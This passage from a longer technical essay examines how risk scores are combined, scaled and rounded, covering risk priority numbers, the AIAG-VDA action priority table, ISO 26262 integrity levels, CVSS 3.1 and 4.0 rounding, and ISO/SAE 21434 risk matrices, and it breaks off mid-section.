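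### When multiplying is right, and when adding is

Multiplication is sound when the labels are proportional to real quantities. If an attack has a yearly probability of 10% and would cost €1 million, its expected loss is €100,000 a year, and converting to another currency doesn't change what that product means. Pickering (2010) states this condition for workplace safety in *Risk Matrices*, where likelihood and consequence have to be on ratio scales. Marichal and Mesiar report the stronger result that, for independent ratio scales, every continuous formula that passes the test is a product of powers of the inputs. *RPNs and Related Metrics*, a help page for ReliaSoft's engineering program, describes such a product as an option. Users attach a quantity to each rating, and if the severity quantities are real dollar amounts, the result is an expected cost. Pickering points out, however, that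 once the quantities are known, the hazards can be ranked without a matrix.

Adding is right when the labels are proportional to the logarithms of the quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose each impact category stands for ten times the loss of the one below, from €1,000 up to €10 million, and each feasibility category stands for ten times the yearly probability of the one below, from 0.01% up to 100%. Attack G then has an expected loss of €1 million a year, B and C €100,000 each, D €10,000, and A, E and F €1,000 each. The sums 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 6 give the same order, including the ties. Multiplying the labels, which run from 1 to 5, gives A a score of 5 and F a score of 9, although the two have the same expected loss.

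For the plain sum to rank attacks by expected loss, the steps on both axes must also be the same size. If each feasibility category stands for only three times the probability of the one below, with 100% still at the top, the order by expected loss becomes G, D, B, A, C, F, E. The plain sum does not give this order, and the analyst would have to give impact about twice the weight of feasibility.

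Security analysts can seldom show that either condition holds. They can define impact categories by ranges in euros, but a feasibility rating is not a probability, so they have to guess the size of its steps. An analyst who multiplies labels from 1 to 5 assumes that the top category is only five times as likely as the bottom one. Adding the labels leaves the ratio between categories open but assumes that it is the same at every step. For feasibility, adding seems easier to defend because the categories span a very wide range of effort.

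### A zero on the scale

Some schemes number their categories from 0. This doesn't affect a ranking by sum, since every attack loses the same amount, but it can change a ranking by product a great deal. If the shop's analyst numbers both scales from 0 to 4, attack A scores 4 × 0 = 0. It then ties with every attack of trivial impact, and only a higher feasibility rating could raise its score. D and F, which scored 10 and 9, tie at 4. Nine of the 25 cells have a product of zero. Krisper objects that a rating of zero can cancel all the other ratings, however extreme they are.

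A zero would be correct for an impossible or harmless attack, but the lowest feasibility category usually means only that the attack is very hard. By Stevens's test, if adding a constant to every value leaves a scale as useful as before, it is not a ratio scale, and products of its values have no fixed meaning. Few analysts would object if a colleague renumbered categories 1 to 5 as 0 to 4, which suggests that these categories do not form a ratio scale.

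### Risk priority numbers and the table that replaced them

Engineers have argued for decades about multiplying ratings in failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which a team lists the ways a product or process can fail and decides which to prevent first. The team rates severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch) from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number.

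Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found that the 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct numbers, unevenly spread between 1 and 1,000. Fifteen combinations score 360, which is higher than the scores of 862 others. One of the fifteen is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a fair chance of detection before production. Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common and that no design check can catch. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, show that the ratings are also not proportional to the quantities they represent. In their example, raising the occurrence rating from 4 to 5 represents a doubling of the failure's frequency, but the product rises only from 60 to 75.

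Some proposed repairs aim to reduce ties. Ciani and colleagues compare several formulas, including 3^S + 3^O + 3^D, where S, O and D are the three ratings. It gives 220 distinct values, the most possible for a formula that treats the ratings alike. But it ranks a failure rated 10, 1 and 1 above one rated 9, 9 and 9, by 59,055 to 59,049, so having fewer ties does not by itself make a ranking better. Braband (2004), in *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, instead used a model of risk to propose the plain sum of the three ratings. The sum takes only 28 values, and up to 75 combinations share one of them. The international standard IEC 60812 has included it since 2018 as an alternative for ratings on a logarithmic scale. Ties are not a flaw on such a scale, because combinations with equal sums represent roughly equal risks.

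The car industry replaced the formula with a table. In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, VDA (AIAG, 2019). According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), one of the most important changes in the risk analysis step is that a rating called action priority replaces the risk priority number. The team reads the rating, which is high (H), medium (M) or low (L), from a table. Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021) reprint the table in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*. Its entries for severity 4 and above are below. The four letters in each cell are for detection ratings of 7–10, 5–6, 2–4 and 1, in that order.

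| Occurrence | Severity 9–10 | Severity 7–8 | Severity 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | H H H H | H H H H | H H M M |
| 6–7 | H H H H | H H H M | M M M L |
| 4–5 | H H H M | H M M M | M L L L |
| 2–3 | H M L L | M M L L | L L L L |
| 1 | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L |

At high priority, the team must improve its controls or justify in writing why the existing ones are adequate. At medium priority it should do so, and at low priority it may. Anackovski and colleagues stress that the table ranks the need for action, not the risk itself.

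Severity counts most. At severity 9 or 10, 76 of the 100 combinations of occurrence and detection have high priority, compared with 56 at severity 7 or 8 and 18 at severity 4 to 6. A failure rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a product of 80 and high priority, while one rated 6, 5 and 6 has a product of 180 and low priority. The old practice already corrected for this in part, since a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the product was (Quality Digest, 2020).

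The table also has weaknesses. At severity 10 and detection 10, raising occurrence from 1 to 2 moves a failure from low priority directly to high. Wheeler's two failures, one rated 10, 9 and 4 and the other 4, 9 and 10, both have high priority, so the table still does not separate them. The handbook also revised the rating scales, however, so the old ratings may not carry over exactly. But anyone who disagrees with a priority can point to the cell and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a formula.

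Wheeler's own alternative is a three-digit code. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, writes the digits in that order, and sorts by the result. This is the impact-first rule, so relabelling the ratings without changing their order does not change the ranking. One reader asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. On a ten-point scale, 811 describes a severe failure that almost never happens and that the team would certainly catch, while 799 describes a slightly less severe one that is common and hard to catch. The action priority table gives 811 a low priority and 799 a high one, so the reader's doubt seems justified.

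### How ISO 26262 adds

ISO 26262, the car safety standard, also uses a table, but its entries follow a sum. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), where a higher controllability rating means that an average driver is less able to avoid the harm. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a total of 10, the highest possible, leads to integrity level D, which has the strictest requirements, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 lead to levels C, B and A. Lower totals have no integrity level.

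Multiplying the ratings could not reproduce this table. An event rated S2, E3 and C2 has a sum of 7 and is level A, while one rated S1, E4 and C3 has a sum of 8 and is level B. Both have a product of 12, so no cut-off on the product can separate them.

The ISO 26262 sum is better justified than most. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard describes neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability as an order of magnitude apart in probability, and its examples suggest a factor of ten. The lowest exposure class covers situations that take up less than 1% of operating time, and the next covers 1% to 10%. These ratings behave like logarithms, as they must for adding them to make sense. Adding severity is harder to justify. The table gives it the same weight, so one step in severity, say from S2 to a fatal S3, counts as much as a tenfold change in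 exposure. That equivalence is a judgement about the value of lives and injuries, which no measurement could confirm.

The standard also has an explicit rule that an event with a zero on any of the three ratings has no integrity level. This changes the result for exactly two combinations. S0 with E4 and C3 adds up to 7, and so does S3 with E4 and C0, so both would otherwise be level A. The override is reasonable because S0 means that nobody is injured and C0 means that drivers can control the situation. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a proposal to adapt the controllability rating to cars that drive themselves, keeps the rule for S0. It also keeps the requirement that higher severity or exposure never lowers the level, the same condition that made 200 pairs of cells safe.

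### Numbers as shorthand for a table

Practitioners can reply that the numbers are only shorthand for a table everyone agreed on in advance, not measurements. Christopher Vallee, a reader who replied to Wheeler, compared the ratings to the inch, which also began as an arbitrary convention and works because people apply it consistently. Other readers thought the debate about scores was excessive because careful descriptions of failures and controls matter more.

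The defence is sound if the table came first. A security team can assign a level to each of the 25 cells, argue about the difficult ones, and then notice that a product with suitable cut-offs gives the same levels. The formula is then a memory aid, and relabelling is harmless because the team would only need another formula for the same table. ISO 26262 is close to this case, since the standard prescribes the table and the sum is a convenient description of it.

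A risk table can't be defended as a considered judgment if its cells were filled in from the product formula. In that case, nobody decided that a catastrophic attack of the lowest feasibility belongs below a moderate attack of medium feasibility; the order follows from the numbers used as category labels. A team can check whether its table has this problem by trying to justify such cells without mentioning the product. This takes an afternoon for 25 cells but is impractical for the 1,000 combinations of the risk priority number, which may be why the handbook groups the ratings into bands.

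Scoring ordinal labels also differs from defining the inch, because the agreed scoring can change which attack ranks first. Changing the length of an inch would not change which of two planks is longer.

Stevens was more lenient than many who cite him. He accepted that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results and saw no good in outlawing them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some evidence supports him. eight2late describes work by Dawes, cited by Hubbard, in which simple weighted sums outperformed clinicians' intuition. Those models had been checked against patients' outcomes. Security teams rarely have outcomes to check against, and agreement within a team is no substitute, because people can agree on levels that don't match the size of the risks, a problem on which Cox proved a well-known theorem.

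Even a properly agreed table justifies only the levels printed in it. Teams often use the product to order attacks within a level, or report that a new control has halved a risk because the score fell from 20 to 10, but the table supports neither step. If the shop's table puts B (the email attack) and C (the undeserved refunds) in the same level, treating B first because 16 is more than 15 relies only on the choice of labels. If the labels were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 instead of 1 to 5, B would still score 16 but C would score 18 and rank first.

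## Scaling and rounding the score to a fixed number of levels

The product of two ratings from 1 to 5 can take 14 different values, from 1 to 25. Organisations usually want about five levels, because they attach a decision to each one, such as accepting the risk, planning a fix or stopping the release. The analyst scales and rounds the product to get these levels, and both steps can change which attacks get priority.

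### Five formulas for the same seven attacks

Let P be the product of impact and feasibility. The shop's analyst could get from the ratings to a level in any of these ways:

- **Fifth, up.** Divide P by 5, so that the highest possible product becomes 5, and round up.
- **Fifth, nearest.** Divide P by 5 and round to the nearest whole number.
- **Min–max.** Subtract the lowest possible product (1), divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest (24), multiply by the length of the new scale (4) and add 1. This simplifies to 1 + (P − 1)/6. Round to the nearest whole number.
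- **Root.** Take the square root of P and round to the nearest whole number.
- **Mean.** Add the two ratings, divide by 2 and round to the nearest whole number.

The table shows each score before and after rounding, with halves going up.

| Attack | Ratings | Fifth, up | Fifth, nearest | Min–max | Root | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (script) | 4, 5 | 4.0 → 4 | 4.0 → 4 | 4.17 → 4 | 4.47 → 4 | 4.5 → 5 |
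| B (email) | 4, 4 | 3.2 → 4 | 3.2 → 3 | 3.5 → 4 | 4.0 → 4 | 4.0 → 4 |
| C (refunds) | 3, 5 | 3.0 → 3 | 3.0 → 3 | 3.33 → 3 | 3.87 → 4 | 4.0 → 4 |
| D (administrator) | 5, 2 | 2.0 → 2 | 2.0 → 2 | 2.5 → 3 | 3.16 → 3 | 3.5 → 4 |
| F (help pages) | 3, 3 | 1.8 → 2 | 1.8 → 2 | 2.33 → 2 | 3.0 → 3 | 3.0 → 3 |
| E (flooding) | 2, 4 | 1.6 → 2 | 1.6 → 2 | 2.17 → 2 | 2.83 → 3 | 3.0 → 3 |
| A (corrupted model) | 5, 1 | 1.0 → 1 | 1.0 → 1 | 1.67 → 2 | 2.24 → 2 | 3.0 → 3 |
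| High-risk set | | B, G | G | B, G | B, C, G | B, C, D, G |

Only the script, G, is high-risk under every formula. The email attack, B, has an impact and feasibility of 4, but it is not high-risk when the analyst divides the score by 5 and rounds to the nearest level.

Attack A, which is severe but hard to carry out, gets level 1 when the analyst divides by 5, level 2 under min–max scaling or the square root, and level 3 under the mean. At level 1 the shop would probably accept the risk without discussion, but at level 3 someone has to write down what to do about it. If a new tool made the attack easier, A would enter the high-risk set and get priority treatment after one step up in feasibility under the mean, two under the square root, and three under the other three formulas.

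The square root and the mean score A differently because the gap between its ratings is as wide as possible. When the ratings are equal, both formulas return that rating, so an attack with 4 and 4 gets 4. As the ratings move apart, the square root falls below the mean. Dividing the product by 5 can lower the score even when the ratings are equal. An attack with 3 and 3, the middle of both scales, has a product of 9 out of a possible 25 and gets level 2.

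### What each formula does to the whole matrix

Counting the 25 cells of the matrix at each level shows how strict a formula is before any attack is on the list.

| Level | Fifth, up | Fifth, nearest | Min–max | Root | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
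| High (4 or 5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Using the mean rates ten cells high, more than three times as many as dividing the product by 5 and rounding to the nearest level. This is mostly because 17 of the 25 cells have a product of 10 or less, so scaling the product linearly puts most cells in the lower levels.

Dividing by 5 and rounding to the nearest level also creates a level 0, below the intended levels 1 to 5. A product of 1 or 2 becomes 0.2 or 0.4, which rounds to 0. None of the seven attacks has such a low product, so the shop's analyst wouldn't notice until someone added a low-impact attack that is hard to carry out. A spreadsheet that looks up the treatment for levels 1 to 5 would then find no entry for it, and a reader might take 0 to mean that there is no risk. Raising every 0 to 1 fixes this, but the analyst has to remember to do it.

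Two formulas can sort cells into similar groups but number those groups differently. For products up to 12, the square root and the rounded fifth produce the same three groups, but the square root numbers them 1, 2 and 3 and the rounded fifth numbers them 0, 1 and 2. Both also put B and C together in the next group, which gets priority treatment as level 4 under the square root but not as level 3 under the rounded fifth.

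Each formula's high-risk set also matches a cut-off on the product. For a cell to be high, the product must be at least 20 if the analyst divides by 5 and rounds to the nearest level, 16 if the analyst divides by 5 and rounds up or uses min–max scaling, and 15 if the analyst takes the square root. The cut-off for the mean is 10, because the mean makes a cell high when its two ratings add up to at least 7. Such ratings have a product of at least 10, while ratings that add up to 6 or less have a product of at most 9.

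If the shop needs only a list of attacks to treat first, choosing among the five formulas therefore means choosing 20, 16, 15 or 10 as the lowest product that puts an attack on the list. *STRIDE-AI* sets an explicit cut-off of 12, which would make eight cells high and put B, C and G on the list. Krisper objects that analysts often choose such thresholds arbitrarily, mainly for simplicity. An analyst who divides by 5 because the scale has five levels has made such a choice, perhaps without knowing that it puts the cut-off between C's product of 15 and B's product of 16.

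A team that agrees on its table first can choose a formula that fits it. The five formulas also differ below the threshold, which matters if the team bases decisions on those levels too.

### Rounding rules and ties

Min–max scaling gives fractions such as 3.33 and 2.5, so it shows the effect of the rounding rule well. The four common rules turn the same scores into these levels:

| Attack | Score | Up | Down | Nearest, halves up | Nearest, halves to even |
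|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4.17 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3.50 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3.33 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.50 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2.33 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2.17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1.67 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High-risk set | | B, C, G | G | B, G | B, G |

Analysts who round up can argue that they never understate a risk, but an attack barely above level 2, such as E, then gets the same level as one just short of 3. Rounding up also makes level 1 almost unreachable. Rounding down does the same to level 5, which then requires a product of exactly 25. Rounding to the nearest level also narrows the levels at the ends of the scale, though less severely. On a scale from 1 to 5, level 1 covers only the scores from 1 to 1.5, half as wide a range as level 2. Two documents can also prescribe different rounding rules for the same score, and even ISO/SAE 21434 contains a rounding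 conflict.

A tie is a score exactly halfway between two levels. Under min–max scaling, products of 4, 10 and 16 give 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so six of the 25 cells are ties. Under the mean, the 12 cells where the two ratings have an odd sum are ties. The other formulas produce no ties, because a whole number divided by 5 never ends in .5, and the square root of a whole number is never halfway between two whole numbers.

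Attack D, the takeover of an administrator's account, scores exactly 2.5. Rounding halves up gives it level 3, while rounding halves to the nearest even number gives it level 2. Rounding halves to even is the default in Python and in IEEE 754, the standard most computers use for arithmetic with fractions.

Python 2 rounded exact halves away from zero, but Python 3 rounds them to the nearest even result, so 2.5 becomes 2 instead of 3. Dickinson's *r82051* (2010) added this change to the notes on Python 3. A scoring script written for Python 2 can therefore give D a different level after an upgrade, even if the script and the ratings stay the same. Some users took the new behaviour for a fault. Storchaka (2018) answered one such report by quoting the documentation and saying that the function works as documented.

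Most other tools give 3. In *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, Bronson (2018) found that JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, C++, Java, Go and Rust all round 2.5 to 3. Excel 97 uses both rules, according to Microsoft's support note *PRB*. A cell formula rounds halves away from zero, while the Round function in the macro language Visual Basic rounds them to even. Moving the calculation of D's level from a cell into a macro that uses Round therefore changes the result from 3 to 2.

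Microsoft's *Bankers' Rounding* explains that always rounding halves in one direction biases the average of many numbers, while rounding halves to even sends about as many up as down, so the errors cancel out. Strategic Finance's *Is Excel’s Rounding Skewing Data* gives an accounting example in which switching to halves to even reduced a bias of $50,000 to $200. This benefit applies to totals and averages, but the shop uses risk levels to compare individual attacks. If it treats D and ignores another attack, or the reverse, the rounding errors on the two do not cancel out.

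On a scale with only five levels, rounding halves to even can also distort the levels. If the score is the mean, 1.5 and 2.5 both become 2, and 3.5 and 4.5 both become 4. Levels 2 and 4 hold nine cells each, level 3 holds five, and levels 1 and 5 hold one each. With halves rounded up, the counts from level 1 to level 5 are 1, 5, 9, 7 and 3. An analyst who sees few attacks at level 3 might conclude that the threats fall into a mild group and a serious group, even though the rounding causes the gap.

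The choice between rounding halves up and rounding them to even can change the high-risk set only when the threshold is odd. At level 4, the only tie that matters is 3.5, which becomes 4 under both rules, so B stays in the set. If the shop started priority treatment at level 3, the deciding tie would be 2.5, and D would be in the set only with halves up. Similarly, if the shop reserved its strictest measures for level 5, G, which scores 4.5 under the mean, would get them only with halves up.

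An analyst can avoid the software's default rounding by using only whole-number arithmetic. For min–max scaling with halves rounded up, the level is the product plus 8, divided by 6, with the remainder dropped. D's product of 10 becomes 18, which gives level 3 in any programming language.

### The highest possible score and the highest observed score

All five formulas use a fixed range, based either on the highest product the scale allows, 25, or on the ratings themselves. Some analysts instead divide by the highest score on their own list, so that the highest-scoring attack always gets the top level. Each attack's level then depends on the other attacks on the list.

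G has the highest product of the seven attacks, 20. If the shop's analyst divides every product by 20, multiplies by 5 and rounds to the nearest level, rounding halves up, B, C and G are rated high. Suppose someone then discovers attack H, in which anyone with a ready-made tool can empty the shop's payment account. H has impact 5 and feasibility 5, so the highest product becomes 25, and B and C both fall to level 3. The shop now gives these two serious attacks less attention, although neither has changed and the shop is in more danger than before.

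| Attack | Original list (highest product 20) | With H added (25) | Original list without G, B and C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | – | 5 | – |
| G | 5 | 4 | – |
| B | 4 | 3 | – |
| C | 4 | 3 | – |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| High-risk set | B, C, G | G, H | D, E, F |

The last column shows the opposite problem. If H never appears and the shop fixes G, B and C, the highest remaining product is 10, for D. D, E and F then all become high, including the flooding attack that only slows the assistant for a few hours. This rule always gives the highest-scoring attack level 5, so the high-risk set can never be empty, however much the shop spends. A manager who compares this year's levels with last year's would see no improvement.

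The method makes some sense if the only goal is to divide a fixed budget among the attacks on today's list, though the products already rank those attacks and the levels add nothing to that ranking.

Min–max scaling can leave much of the range empty when one value is extreme. *Step 3*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns of this for composite indicators, such as country rankings that merge many statistics into one number. The effect can be severe for risk scores in money. With tenfold steps between the categories on both axes, the expected yearly losses run from €1,000 for A, E and F to €1 million for G, with B and C at €100,000. Min–max scaling gives G level 5 and B a score of 1.40, which rounds to 1. All six attacks other than G end up at level 1, although the largest expected loss among them is a hundred times the smallest.

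Scaling each rating by its observed range before combining them has the less visible effect of changing their weights. On the shop's list, impact runs from 2 to 5 and feasibility from 1 to 5. If the analyst stretches both to a scale from 0 to 1, one step of impact counts for a third and one step of feasibility for a quarter. A, E and F have the same mean on the full scales, but after stretching, A scores 0.50, F 0.42 and E 0.38. Adding an attack with impact 1 would make the steps equal again and restore the tie.

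*Step 4* (Del Sorbo, 2019) lists six ways to normalise data, including min–max scaling, ranking and distance to a reference. Unless the analyst fixes the reference in advance, changes to the list of attacks can alter the levels. For risk scores, the obvious reference is the highest score the scheme allows, which Lautenbach and colleagues divide by in HEAVENS 2.0.

### How CVSS version 3.1 rounds

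Rounding up can make a score one level too high because of the way computers store fractions. Attack C has a product of 15, and a fifth of that is exactly 3. But most computers store 0.2 as a binary number that is very slightly too large. A program that multiplies C's impact by 0.2 and then by its feasibility gets 3.0000000000000004, which rounds up to 4 and puts C in the high-risk set. Multiplying the two ratings first and then multiplying by 0.2 gives exactly 3.

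CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, had to deal with this problem in public, because many organisations calculate its scores with their own software and expect the same answers. FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, sets out the formula in the specification of version 3.1. A software flaw gets a base score between 0.0 and 10.0. If the effects of the flaw stay within the part of the system that contains it, the score is

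base score = Roundup(min(impact + exploitability, 10)),

where impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)]. The letters c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Exploitability is the quantity E that some vehicle analysts use as a feasibility rating. CVSS therefore adds its two parts where most risk scores multiply them. It also caps the sum at 10, and some tools for scoring attacks on AI systems use caps and multipliers as well.

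Roundup returns the smallest number with one decimal place that is equal to or higher than its input, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays at 4.0. NIST's *CVSS v3 Equations* gives the same definition and examples for version 3.0, where the function was called "Round up". A program that followed this definition literally could still return the wrong result. In FIRST's example, many systems calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which a simple program rounds up to 0.4 instead of 0.3.

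FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) lists a flaw that its online calculator scored differently under the two versions. An attacker has to touch the device, needs some privileges and a user's help, and can put the device out of service. The base score is 5.0. Because nobody has confirmed the cause, the score is multiplied by 0.92, which gives exactly 4.6. In binary arithmetic the result is 4.6000000000000005, which a simple program rounds up to 4.7.

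Version 3.1, published in June 2019, suggests a procedure that avoids this. The program multiplies the score by 100,000 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which removes any error beyond the fifth decimal place. If the last four digits are all zero, the score already has a single decimal and stays as it is. Otherwise the program rounds up to the next tenth, using only whole numbers in the calculation. For the flaw above, the nearest whole number is 460,000, so the score is 4.6.

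The effect on scores was small but not negligible. FIRST reports that just under 7% of metric combinations had an Environmental Score (the score adjusted to one organisation's systems) 0.1 higher in version 3.1 than in 3.0, and less than 1% had one 0.1 lower. No score moved by more than 0.1. These figures do not isolate the effect of rounding, because version 3.1 also corrected a different fault. In version 3.0, raising the loss of confidentiality from low to high could lower the score, from 5.6 to 5.5 in FIRST's example, because one term in the formula grew too fast near the top of the scale. FIRST reduced that term.

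Not every program follows the newer procedure. A contributor to one software library, taladrane, reported that the library lacked the Roundup function and returned 10.0 for a flaw whose correct score is 9.9.

### A tenth of a point and the severity label

CVSS also labels scores as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 and above). A difference of a tenth of a point matters little if the reader sees only the number, but at each cut-off it changes the label.

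Suppose a flaw lets a user with an ordinary account on a computer take it over completely, but only under conditions that the attacker does not control. Its impact score is 5.87 and its exploitability score is 1.05, which add up to 6.92. Roundup turns this into 7.0, so the flaw is rated high. Rounding to the nearest tenth would give 6.9, a medium rating. An organisation that promises to fix high-severity flaws within a month would have to fix this one within that time only because CVSS rounds up.

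The formula can also round twice. Roundup is applied to the base score, and the temporal score, which adjusts it for things that change over time, multiplies the rounded number by further factors and rounds up again. For example, a base sum of 4.02 rounds up to 4.1. If the exploit works in most situations, the factor is 0.97, and the product, 3.977, rounds up to 4.0, which is medium. With a single rounding at the end, 4.02 × 0.97 = 3.8994 rounds up to 3.9, which is low.

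That cut-off also affects merchants that process credit cards. FIRST explains that the payment card industry adopted CVSS in its data security standard in 2007. To comply, merchants must show that none of their systems has a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more.

The label is less precise than the score makes it look. FIRST's working group first sorted real flaws into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it matched those groups as closely as possible. The group accepted deviations of 0.5. According to FIRST, a combination that the experts expected to be high may score anywhere between 6.6 and 9.3, so its label may be medium or critical. FIRST also says that correcting one deviation caused worse ones elsewhere. These deviations can be several times as large as any error that rounding can cause. Careful rounding makes two programs agree,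 but it doesn't correct the deviations.

### What version 4 does instead

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the formula with a table. Its metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST grouped into 270 sets of comparable severity. FIRST ordered the sets from least to most severe using experts' comparisons of representative combinations. Experts then decided which sets mark the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and each set then got a score within its band. Assigning labels before scores also makes an agreed risk matrix easier to defend. The cut-offs remain at 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0 for compatibility with version 3.

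A second step separates flaws within a set. The most severe combination in the set gets the score from the table. For a milder combination, the calculator finds, for each group of metrics, how far the score would drop if the flaw belonged to the next lower set. It multiplies each drop by the fraction of the way the flaw lies toward that lower set, averages the results, subtracts the average from the table score and rounds to one decimal place. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

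Rounding can still decide the label. Suppose a set has a table score of 7.1, and only two groups of metrics have a lower set, which scores 0.6 points less in the first group and 0.9 less in the second. A flaw halfway down the first group and at the top of the second has reductions of 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so its score is 6.95. Rounding halves up gives 7.0, which is high. But a program that subtracts 0.15 from 7.1 in binary arithmetic gets 6.949999999999999, which rounds to 6.9, or medium.

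The version 4 specification calls for rounding to one decimal place but does not say how to round halves, and it has no counterpart to the rounding advice in version 3.1. This gap has already caused trouble in a software library for version 4. After Xsze (2024) reported wrong results, one of the project's developers replied that the aim was to match the official calculator. The developer also called it unfortunate that floating-point arithmetic, which produces these errors, had been chosen. In practice, the official calculator therefore determines the rounding that the specification leaves open.

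A method can assign severity labels without calculating a numerical score. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses a decision table that maps groups of metrics directly to a severity label. The flaw in the example would keep the label of its set regardless of scaling or rounding. However, every flaw in a set gets the same label, so a team with forty high-severity flaws needs another way to decide which to fix first.

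## A complete calculation under the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company determine the risk value with a table or a formula, and Annex H of the standard gives an example of each. The two examples give different values for some attacks, usually 2 from one and 3 from the other. This difference matters because many companies start to act on a risk at a value of 3.

### From attack routes to a risk value

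A 2026 guideline from TTVMA, Taiwan's association of vehicle manufacturers, works through the calculation for the two headlamp attacks in the standard's example. One is a faked signal that switches the lights off at night, and the other is flooding that keeps them on low beam.

| Step | Faked signal | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to safety, finances, operation, privacy | severe, major, major, negligible | moderate, moderate, moderate, negligible |
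| Impact rating (worst category) | severe | moderate |
| Feasibility of each route | phone network: high; Bluetooth: medium; diagnostic port: low | phone network: 20 points, low; adapter in the diagnostic port: 24 points, low |
| Feasibility rating (easiest route) | high | low |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 |
| Treatment | reduce | retain |

The guideline's example rules allow a company to retain a risk rated 1 or 2 if it records its reasons and keeps monitoring the risk. At 3 or above, the company has to avoid the risk, reduce it or share it, for instance through insurance.

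The two results are hard to compare because the guideline rates the faked signal by the attacker's distance and the flooding by attack potential. One flooding route also starts in the phone network, so rating it by distance would make it highly feasible and give it a risk value of 3, which is too high to retain. Rating both threats by attack potential would probably lower the faked signal's risk value. Both attacks can begin by taking over the navigation unit through the phone network, and if faking the signal takes the same 20 points of effort, its risk value falls from 5 to 3.

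The impact rating is also open to dispute. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), based on a draft of the standard, rates the unexpected loss of the headlamps as major. That rating would lower the guideline's risk value from 5 to 4.

Most routes have several steps, so an analyst also needs a rule for combining the steps' points. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a method for drawing attack routes and their consequences in one diagram, adds up the points of all the steps an attacker must complete. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, instead take the highest score on each factor across the steps.

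Suppose an attack has two steps, each requiring a month (4), a proficient attacker (3), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised equipment (4). Taking the highest score on each factor gives 12 points and high feasibility, while adding the scores for both steps gives 24 points and low feasibility. If the harm is severe, the risk value is 5 with the highest scores and 3 with the added scores. Adding counts the same skills and tools twice, but taking the highest score leaves out the second month of work. An analyst who scores the time as two months (17) and counts the other factors once gets 25 points, very low feasibility and a risk value of 2.

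### The example matrix and the example formula

Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, reproduce the example matrix from Annex H, and it matches the one in the Taiwanese guideline:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
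| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The annex's example formula is

R = 1 + I × F,

where I is a number for the impact rating and F a number for the feasibility rating. If negligible, moderate, major and severe impact count as 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, and very low, low, medium and high feasibility also count as 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, the formula gives these results:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact (0) | Moderate (1) | Major (1.5) | Severe (2) |
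|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low (1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Medium (1.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| High (2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Published results support only some of these input values. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) applies the formula to seven attacks, and the scores fit the values for severe and negligible impact and for low and high feasibility. None of the seven attacks had major or moderate impact, or medium or very low feasibility, so anyone using the formula should check those four values in the annex.

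With these values, the formula and the matrix agree exactly in 12 of the 16 cells. In the other four, the result depends partly on the rounding rule:

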